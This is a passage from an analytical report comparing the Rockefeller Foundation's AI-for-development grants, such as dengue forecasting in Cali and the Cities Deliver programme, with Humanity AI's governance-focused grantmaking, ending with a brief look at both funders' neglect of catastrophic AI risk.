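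The university's figure is probably better, because its account is also more exact elsewhere. The university names the statistic behind the 93% and claims in its headline only that the system forecasts cases, whereas the Foundation claims in its own that the system anticipates outbreaks. Even so, 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts were false and how many rises in cases the system missed. The reviewers also came from the two institutions that built and tested the system.

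The project has an outside evaluator, Cubo Social, but the May release includes none of its findings. Those findings will matter more than the forecast scores because the project aims to reduce the number of cases.

A fall in dengue in Cali would not by itself show that the system worked. Cases were already declining steadily in July 2025, the month before the health department began its test, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Cali Takes Action Against Dengue* (2025). Cali has also released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to pass on the virus. Official data show falls of 41 to 54% in the areas treated earlier, according to the World Mosquito Program's *Cali Combats Dengue Fever with Wolbachia*. The city could separate the effects by acting on the forecasts in some randomly chosen areas first and comparing them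 with the rest.

The Foundation's figure of 2.2 million people covered is the total population of the 174 areas. The planned expansion to Cartagena will add to that number, but the model may not transfer easily. *Forecasting Dengue* found that the statistical links between climate and dengue differed among the four cities it covered, which did not include Cartagena.

### Cities Deliver

Cities Deliver, the programme the Foundation launched with the OpenAI Foundation on 14 October 2026, is much larger than these projects. It will pay nonprofits and other organisations to work with city governments on public health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement. RF Catalytic Capital, a charity affiliated with the Foundation, makes the grants. Applications closed on 29 November.

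The grants come in two tracks. Seed grants of $500,000 to just under $1 million pay for a first pilot in a city, and Scale grants of $1 million to $2 million expand a project that already has early results. Each grant runs for 24 months. The grantee receives half the money at the start and the other half after documenting a mid-term milestone, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Cities Deliver* page.

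If the whole $50 million goes out in grants, it will fund 25 projects at the maximum grant size or 100 at the minimum. The target is to reach up to 100 million residents. Reaching all of them would mean spending 50 cents per person, and the average project would have to reach 4 million people if there were 25 grants, or 1 million if there were 100.

Whether that is realistic depends on what counts as reaching someone. If living in an area that a forecast covers is enough, about 45 systems the size of Cali's would meet the target. If a resident has to receive a service, the target looks very ambitious. At 50 cents per person, the $200,000 grant in Rio would have to reach 400,000 people, more than 17 times the population of Jardim Maravilha.

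The two foundations present the $50 million as a joint commitment, and there is no known public breakdown of their shares. Counting the full amount as Rockefeller money would be wrong.

Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026) sets out the rules. Applicants need a letter from a city official with authority over the service, and the project must serve vulnerable or underserved communities. Anything created with grant money, including software and models, must carry an open licence, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy and security. The rules neither require nor favour OpenAI's models, which matters because critics of such partnerships worry about AI developers' influence.

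Two of the rules could limit the results. Grantees can't pass any of the money to the city or use it to buy equipment. These rules stop a city from using the grant to cover a budget shortfall, but they also leave the city to pay for the crews, vehicles and sensors needed to act on a forecast.

Projects must also make meaningful use of recent generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Conventional machine learning alone doesn't qualify, but that appears to be what Cali's forecasting model uses. The Foundation presents Cali's work as an example for the new programme, yet a city copying it would apparently have to add a chatbot or something similar. This requirement is hard to reconcile with starting from residents' needs, since a forecast may be all a health department needs.

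The planned grant period is May 2027 to April 2029, so evidence on outcomes is unlikely before 2028.

### Farming and health

Digital Green, a nonprofit that works with small-scale farmers, runs Farmer.Chat, an AI assistant that answers farming questions by phone. It has nearly two million users, though that count could include people who asked one question and never came back.

In its November 2025 release, the Foundation credits its investments with helping Digital Green "boost farmer outputs" in Africa and South Asia, but it cites no trial to support this. A convincing trial would offer Digital Green's app to some randomly chosen villages a season or two before others, then compare harvests and incomes. Comparing users with non-users would give much weaker evidence, because farmers who seek out advice are probably more ambitious or better off to begin with.

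The lack of such evidence matters a good deal because the "missed use" argument depends on the advice being better than none. Harvests are fairly easy to measure, and a service with nearly two million users has enough people for a large trial.

In health, the Foundation also backs a dengue platform at ARTPARK, an Indian nonprofit, and a parallel project in Brazil. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service sends new mothers personal advice by phone and now takes climate data into account. In *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, Hamilton describes a mother who fell ill after giving birth and hesitated because the nearest hospital was two hours away. Her story shows why quick advice could save a life, but not how often PROMPTS gets women to hospital in time.

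### Help for governments

The AI Readiness Project is the currently funded project closest to the governance work the Foundation discussed at Bellagio. The Center for Civic Futures, a US nonprofit, already held regular meetings for AI officials from more than 30 states. With the Foundation's support, it set out to include all 50 states, the territories and tribal nations by 2026, run at least ten state pilots that year, and open a public library of policies and case studies.

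Officials in its three working groups write guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), on the public-sector workforce, and on testing AI for performance and bias. They also share templates for buying AI, which apply Marietje Schaake's point in *AI+1* that governments can demand accountability through their contracts. A state can put some pressure on sellers by refusing to buy untested systems. But the project covers how governments use AI and gives them no new power over the companies that build it.

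Its published goals are numbers of members, pilots and documents. A state could take part in everything and still wrongly deny someone benefits, so the useful test would be whether errors and waiting times fell in the services that tried AI.

The Development Finance Observatory also serves governments, along with journalists and researchers. ONE Data, part of the anti-poverty ONE Campaign, built it with $4 million from the Foundation and Google.org combined, and it opened on 14 October 2026. Users ask questions in ordinary language about aid, budgets and debt, and can trace each number to its source. The Rockefeller Foundation's *ONE Data Launches AI Platform That Transforms International Development Sector* says calculations that took months will take minutes, though this is so far the builders' own estimate.

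### Work and electricity

The Institute for Human Flourishing, which is based in India and launched in New York in September 2026, is meant to produce the kind of evidence that many of these projects lack. Business leader Ravi Venkatesan founded it, and Urvashi Aneja runs it. Its planned Livelihoods Lab will test ways for people and AI to work together in real organisations. The Rockefeller Foundation says the institute has promised to publish every finding "regardless of outcome". This promise is valuable because funders and grantees both have reasons to publicise only the successes. A second project, the AI and Jobs Observatory, will track workers' experiences.

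All In for Jobs, a coalition launched in October 2026, is only partly about AI. Its funders have committed over $800 million and will choose up to 250 US communities that have lost jobs in recent decades or face new losses to AI and automation. The help they describe is mostly childcare, transport and training, which laid-off workers need whatever caused the job loss. Counting the $800 million as AI funding would therefore be misleading, and most of the coalition's members are organisations other than the Rockefeller Foundation. The Foundation expects the partners to begin regular meetings in January 2027.

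The most unusual project aims to make AI a source of income for poor communities. Many African villages get their power from mini-grids, small local networks with their own generators. Developers often build them larger than current demand requires because they expect demand to grow, so in the early years much of the power goes unsold and the grid relies on subsidies.

The Emergent Grid Project will place small amounts of computing equipment beside such grids and sell the computing power. The equipment would be an anchor customer, a large and dependable buyer whose payments help cover the grid's costs. The Rockefeller Foundation says the first sites include Sierra Leone, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and projects new or more reliable electricity for about 85,000 people.

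The project could easily fail financially. AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so their owner will want to run them day and night, but a solar mini-grid has spare power mainly around midday. The computers may not pay for themselves if they run only then, but running them all the time may leave them competing with the village for power unless the developer builds extra capacity. The Foundation has at least set up the project as a test, with an independent evaluation of whether the sales improve the grid's finances without making electricity more expensive or less reliable for residents.

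### How much goes to AI governance

The published amounts allow only a rough estimate of the Foundation's AI funding. The $18 million reported in 2025, the $4 million for the observatory and the $50 million for Cities Deliver add up to about $72 million, almost all of it for using AI. Joint funding accounts for $54 million of this, so the Foundation's contribution is between $18 million and $72 million. The AI Readiness Project is the only large current programme that is mainly about governance, and its announcement gives no amount. None of the programmes described here funds research on making advanced AI models safe.

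The estimate excludes the Institute for Human Flourishing and the Emergent Grid Project because figures for them were unavailable. It also relies on announcements, and a foundation is more likely to issue a press release about a flood warning system than about a small grant for policy research. The share for governance could therefore be higher than estimated.

Searching the Foundation's grants database for "artificial intelligence" would not give a reliable split. The Rio grant, for example, seems to appear there twice. The first record, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Columbia University*, says the grant is for using AI to help two neighbourhoods cope with extreme weather. The second, the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Trustees of Columbia University in the City of New York 2024*, has the same amount and start date but a later end date, and describes the work as technical assistance on floods,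 without mentioning AI. A keyword search would miss the second record, and adding up both would count the same $200,000 twice. Someone would have to read the grants one by one and decide what each was for.

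## Humanity AI and where its approach differs from the Foundation's

Most of the money the Foundation has announced for AI pays for using the technology, while Humanity AI's first shared grants mostly went to research, advocacy and journalism about who controls it. Ten US foundations launched Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Omidyar Network and the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation co-chair it. The other eight founding partners are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla, and David and Lucile Packard foundations, and the Siegel Family Endowment.

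The initiative covers democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of these areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

### Why the Rockefeller name appears

The confusion over the Foundation's role comes from the name of the initiative's fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (RPA). In 1991, members of the Rockefeller family set up a public charity, The Philanthropic Collaborative, to help their relatives give money together. In 2002, a team of advisers left the family office and moved into an existing charity to form RPA, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Respect for the Sector* (2021). That charity was probably the Collaborative, since Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* gives 1991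 as the year RPA gained charitable status.

RPA grew out of the Rockefeller family's own giving almost 90 years after John D. Rockefeller set up the Foundation, which Inside Philanthropy calls "long-independent". The two are separate charities but have worked together. RPA was the fiscal sponsor of 100 Resilient Cities, a programme the Foundation paid for in the 2010s.

RPA holds Humanity AI's shared money, employs its staff and makes its grants, so the funders don't have to set up a new charity. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Fiscal Sponsorship* also lists checking applicants and running a project's personnel and finance work among the services it offers. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory lists RPA's usual fee as 5 to 12% of the money distributed each year, and sometimes less for large projects. That entry is probably old, because it lists 45 sponsored projects and RPA now has more than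 100. RPA's fee for Humanity AI doesn't appear to be public.

There is no known announcement that the Foundation has joined Humanity AI or given it money. In September 2026 the initiative still described itself as the work of "10 leading philanthropies", and Humanity AI (2026) still listed the same founding partners. A July press release mentioned "a growing number" of funding partners without naming any new ones, so an unannounced contribution is possible.

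### How the $500 million works

Part of the $500 million is aligned grants, which each member makes from its own budget towards the shared aims. The rest goes into a pooled fund, which RPA manages for the members. The members have not published the split between the two.

The MacArthur Foundation gave its first $10 million of aligned grants to eight organisations. The AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each, and Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each. Most of these organisations study AI policy or its effects on society, and the Pulitzer Center supports journalists who report on AI.

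MacArthur calls the $500 million "new investments", but it's hard to tell how much of it is additional, because members can count aligned grants they would have made without the coalition. Comparing each member's AI grants before and after October 2025 would give a better idea.

The pooled fund is easier to follow. In May 2026 the members announced $18 million from it, less than 4% of the $500 million. They awarded $8 million straight away and kept $10 million for an open call. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, to:

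- AI Now Institute
- Center for Democracy and Technology
- Center on Resilience & Digital Justice
- Council on Foreign Relations, for its LEAD AI programme
- Distributed AI Research Institute
- Kinfolk Tech
- Partnership on AI
- Pulitzer Center
- Student Defense
- TechEquity

The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society on how communities can have a say in how AI is created and used. It will start with meetings in public libraries. AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society have therefore received money from both MacArthur and the pooled fund, so the coalition's early grants reached fewer organisations than the combined total of the two lists.

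Beth Goldberg became Humanity AI's first executive director in July 2026, after eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free public-interest software. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) says Goldberg will oversee the strategy and the $500 million commitment. It is unclear how much authority this gives her over members' aligned grants, since that money stays in the members' own budgets.

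The $10 million open call followed on 10 September. It offered US organisations between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years, and applications closed on 21 October. It covered education, labour and the economy, and the arts and humanities, but not democracy or security.

### The argument about who decides

John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said at the launch that AI often seems to be happening "to us rather than with us and for us", and that the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies" and their leaders. Michele Jawando, who heads Omidyar Network, said that "AI is not destiny, it is design", meaning that its effects depend on who builds it, who benefits and whose values shape it, and that people acting together can still change all three.

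Jawando also objected to what companies now promise from AI. "Most of what we're offered right now is efficiency," Jawando said, according to MarketBeat. "But that's not flourishing."

This view has some public support in the United States. The Ford Foundation cites Pew research in which 55% of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This finding is a reason to give people more say, but it doesn't show what they would do with it, and it doesn't apply to farmers in Kenya or India.

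The harder problem is deciding who "people" are. Humanity AI's open call favours projects in which those most affected by AI set the goals, but the affected groups may disagree with each other. For example, translators may want a hospital to stop using translation software, while patients who speak a rare language want it to use more. A funder that supports only one of these groups is taking a side. The ten foundations are also unelected, so Palfrey's objection to leaving decisions to a few institutions applies to them too. It applies less strongly because they can pay people to argue for a rule but cannot impose an AI system on anyone.

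### Where they agree

The two approaches are closest on jobs. Humanity AI wants AI to enhance workers rather than replace them, and the Foundation's jobs coalition wants to keep people employed as AI and automation spread. Tonya Allen, president of the McKnight Foundation, a partner in that coalition, took a position similar to Palfrey's. She said that "technology alone should not decide who benefits" and that the people closest to the change must have the power to shape it, according to The Rockefeller Foundation.

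Both funders also like projects that give residents a voice. At Jigsaw, Goldberg helped Bowling Green, Kentucky, use AI to run what Omidyar Network calls the largest digital town hall in America. Cities Deliver invites proposals for "participatory decision-making" under civic engagement, and the Bowling Green project would fit that description. Both also favour open results. Cities Deliver requires open licences for what its grants produce, and Humanity AI prioritises open models.

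### Whether to promote the use of AI

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) rules out projects mainly about spreading specific AI tools or teaching people to use them. It suggests instead that teachers might meet to write guidelines for AI in schools, or that workers might challenge surveillance software. Projects don't have to use AI, whereas every Cities Deliver project must.

One reason to leave out adoption is that many others already fund it. Tracy McFerrin, a consultant to charities, points out that people with "financial or institutional incentives to speed adoption" drive much of the public discussion. In *When Is AI in the Public's Interest?*, McFerrin (2026) wants funders to ask first whether a use of AI serves the public. In the United States, where AI companies advertise heavily and give away basic versions of their products, another grant to promote a chatbot probably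 adds little.

The case for promoting use is stronger where companies see few customers. Mark Suzman, chief executive of the Gates Foundation, is organising 60 companies and charities to make AI work in more languages. The foundation warned that when a pregnant woman in Malawi says her waters have broken, a model with poor data could translate this as saying that she had "thrown away water". Suzman said the work would be worth doing "even if AI was frozen right now" (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*), so promoting use need not mean supporting a race to build more powerful models. He also wanted governments to regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and children, which suggests he sees promoting use and regulating AI as compatible.

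Developers make the same case for charities in rich countries. An Anthropic employee wrote in Fortune (2025) that AI remained largely out of reach for nonprofits, though not for lack of interest. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Why AI Is a Crucial Partner for Nonprofits*, OpenAI's head of global policy argued that charities that help people learn to use AI "democratize opportunity". Both claims may be true, but both companies gain when more people use their products, so a funder should want evidence from someone else.

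The two funders differ less than the open call suggests. The call's exclusion applies to $10 million, or 2% of Humanity AI's planned total. MacArthur has its own programme, AI Opportunity, to "expand who creates, uses, and benefits from AI", an aim that sounds much like the Foundation's. The pooled grant to Student Defense will help colleges and universities, especially those with few resources, decide how to adopt AI.

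Geography explains part of the remaining difference. Humanity AI's open call is for US communities, while many of the Foundation's projects are in places where people might have no service at all without an AI tool. Humanity AI could be right about US schools and the Foundation right about crop advice in Kenya.

Farmer.Chat still needs a randomised trial, and Humanity AI's approach needs a similar test. For example, if Humanity AI pays workers to negotiate rules for AI at some warehouses, researchers could compare pay, injuries and staff turnover there with those at similar warehouses without such rules.

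### Whether to work with AI developers

The Foundation works with AI developers and their charities. Besides Cities Deliver, it backs RAISE US, a job-training initiative launched in June 2026 and led by Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers, according to The Next Web (2026), and RAISE US had raised more than $500 million of its $1 billion target by its launch. HRD's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* explains that only philanthropies fund the initiative's policy lab, to keep the lab's advice independent of the companies.

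In its open call, Humanity AI gives priority to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. It seeks to fund work "beyond closed, proprietary models owned by for-profit companies", though projects that use closed models can still apply.

The OpenAI Foundation attracts particular criticism because it is so close to the company. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, January 2026) reported that the foundation and the company shared all but one board member. Most of the foundation's wealth was a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. It is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets a year as most large foundations do. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Four months later, TechEquity was among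 the groups that received $500,000 from Humanity AI.

Critics also worry about pressure on charities that speak out. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, demanding internal communications and looking for links to Musk. Some observers dismissed a $2 million OpenAI programme for research on AI harms as "grantwashing", arguing that small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest and leave the largest risks unexamined.

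OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, defends the shared structure by saying that the charity has more to give away when the company does well. That is true, but it also means the charity profits when people use more of OpenAI's products. A few city projects would have a tiny direct effect on a $130 billion charity. A bigger risk is that OpenAI becomes the familiar choice in city halls and officials who like the projects become reluctant to criticise the company.

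Another concern is that charities could become dependent on their AI suppliers. Keosha Varela, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns that free tools and staff may not stay free, and that switching suppliers can be expensive. Charities also hold sensitive records on matters such as abuse, disability and homelessness. Varela wants charities to have at least an equal say in how AI companies store those records and whether the companies can train models on them.

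Varela also gives the main argument for accepting help, which is that charities face growing needs after the closure of USAID and other funding cuts, and AI companies are offering them tools and trained staff they could not otherwise afford. Andrew Sweet explains the Foundation's partnerships similarly. Refusing to work with developers would protect a charity's independence, but the people it serves might get worse help.

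Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's money comes without strict conditions. PICO California, a network of community groups, received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation while belonging to a coalition that campaigns for more accountability from OpenAI. The network reported no unusual limits on its advocacy and planned to stay in the coalition. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) also describes the foundation's latest $50 million fund for nonprofits as "product-agnostic", meaning that grantees can use any company's tools or none. Cities Deliver has a similar rule. Still, one grantee's experience is limited evidence, and a charity that hopes for a second grant may soften its criticism without being asked.

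Richard Tofel, a former president of the news organisation ProPublica, faces the same dilemma in journalism. OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash, many times what Microsoft and Google have given. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) accepts that newsrooms need the money and doesn't think they should vet donors for their politics or business practices, but he urges caution about OpenAI.

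The argument for independence seems strongest for organisations that scrutinise AI companies. In November 2026, AI Now published *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque on whether the corporate structures of leading AI companies hold them to their promises to benefit humanity. The report quotes such promises from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (Lévesque, 2026). It would be awkward for any of the three to pay for that kind of work. A flood warning service would risk much less by accepting their help.

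Humanity AI also has ties to the technology industry. Its director came from Google, its grantee the Partnership on AI brings companies together with academics and civil society, and the Packard and Omidyar fortunes came from Hewlett-Packard and eBay. Companies train most open-weight models too, so charities that use them still depend on developers. But a charity can keep using an open-weight model if its maker raises prices or withdraws it, provided the charity can find the staff and computers to run it.

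The results of Cities Deliver could help settle part of this dispute. If nearly all grantees choose OpenAI's models despite being free to use others, the partnership may be steering them, although they may just prefer those models. It would also help to know what cities pay once the grants end, whether any switch suppliers, and whether the Foundation publishes a bad result from a project that uses its partner's technology.

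### Attention to catastrophic risk

Neither Humanity AI nor the Foundation prioritises catastrophic risks from AI, such as someone starting an engineered pandemic with an AI system's help, or humans losing control of advanced AI. These risks are absent from the Foundation's known programmes and its leaders' main statements.

Humanity AI's "security" area is less similar to the Rockefeller Foundation's approach than its name suggests. The MacArthur Foundation gives driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples. Omidyar Network adds security risks in critical sectors such as climate and energy. The launch announcement acknowledges that people are thinking about risks to national security but doesn't mention loss of control.

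None of the descriptions of the pooled grants mentions catastrophic risk, though the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI have remits broad enough to include it. Among MacArthur's aligned grants, the closest to the subject is $2 million for AI Now's work on national security, followed by $1 million for New America, part of which is for work on AI and geopolitics. Humanity AI's funding therefore comes slightly closer to addressing catastrophic risk than the Foundation's does. Its grantees also press for more accountability from AI companies, which could reduce catastrophic risks even if the grantees have other harms in mind.

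The Foundation and Humanity AI both give far less than funders who specialise in the subject. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is twice the total Humanity AI had announced from its pooled fund by September 2026.

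The existence of such funders is a reasonable excuse for the Foundation, which knows more about farming and health than about testing AI models, but a weaker one for Humanity AI. Palfrey objects to a few companies making decisions that affect everyone, and releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is one of the clearest examples of such a decision. Humanity AI's preference for open-weight models also bears on this risk, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, and users can remove its safeguards. This matters little for the models that a school or theatre is likely to use today, but it would matter a great deal for a model with dangerous abilities.

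MacArthur is only one of ten funders, so a full list of the members' aligned grants, sorted by purpose, would be the best evidence of Humanity AI's priorities. Humanity AI has nearly four years left and could still fund independent tests of the most capable models through its security area.
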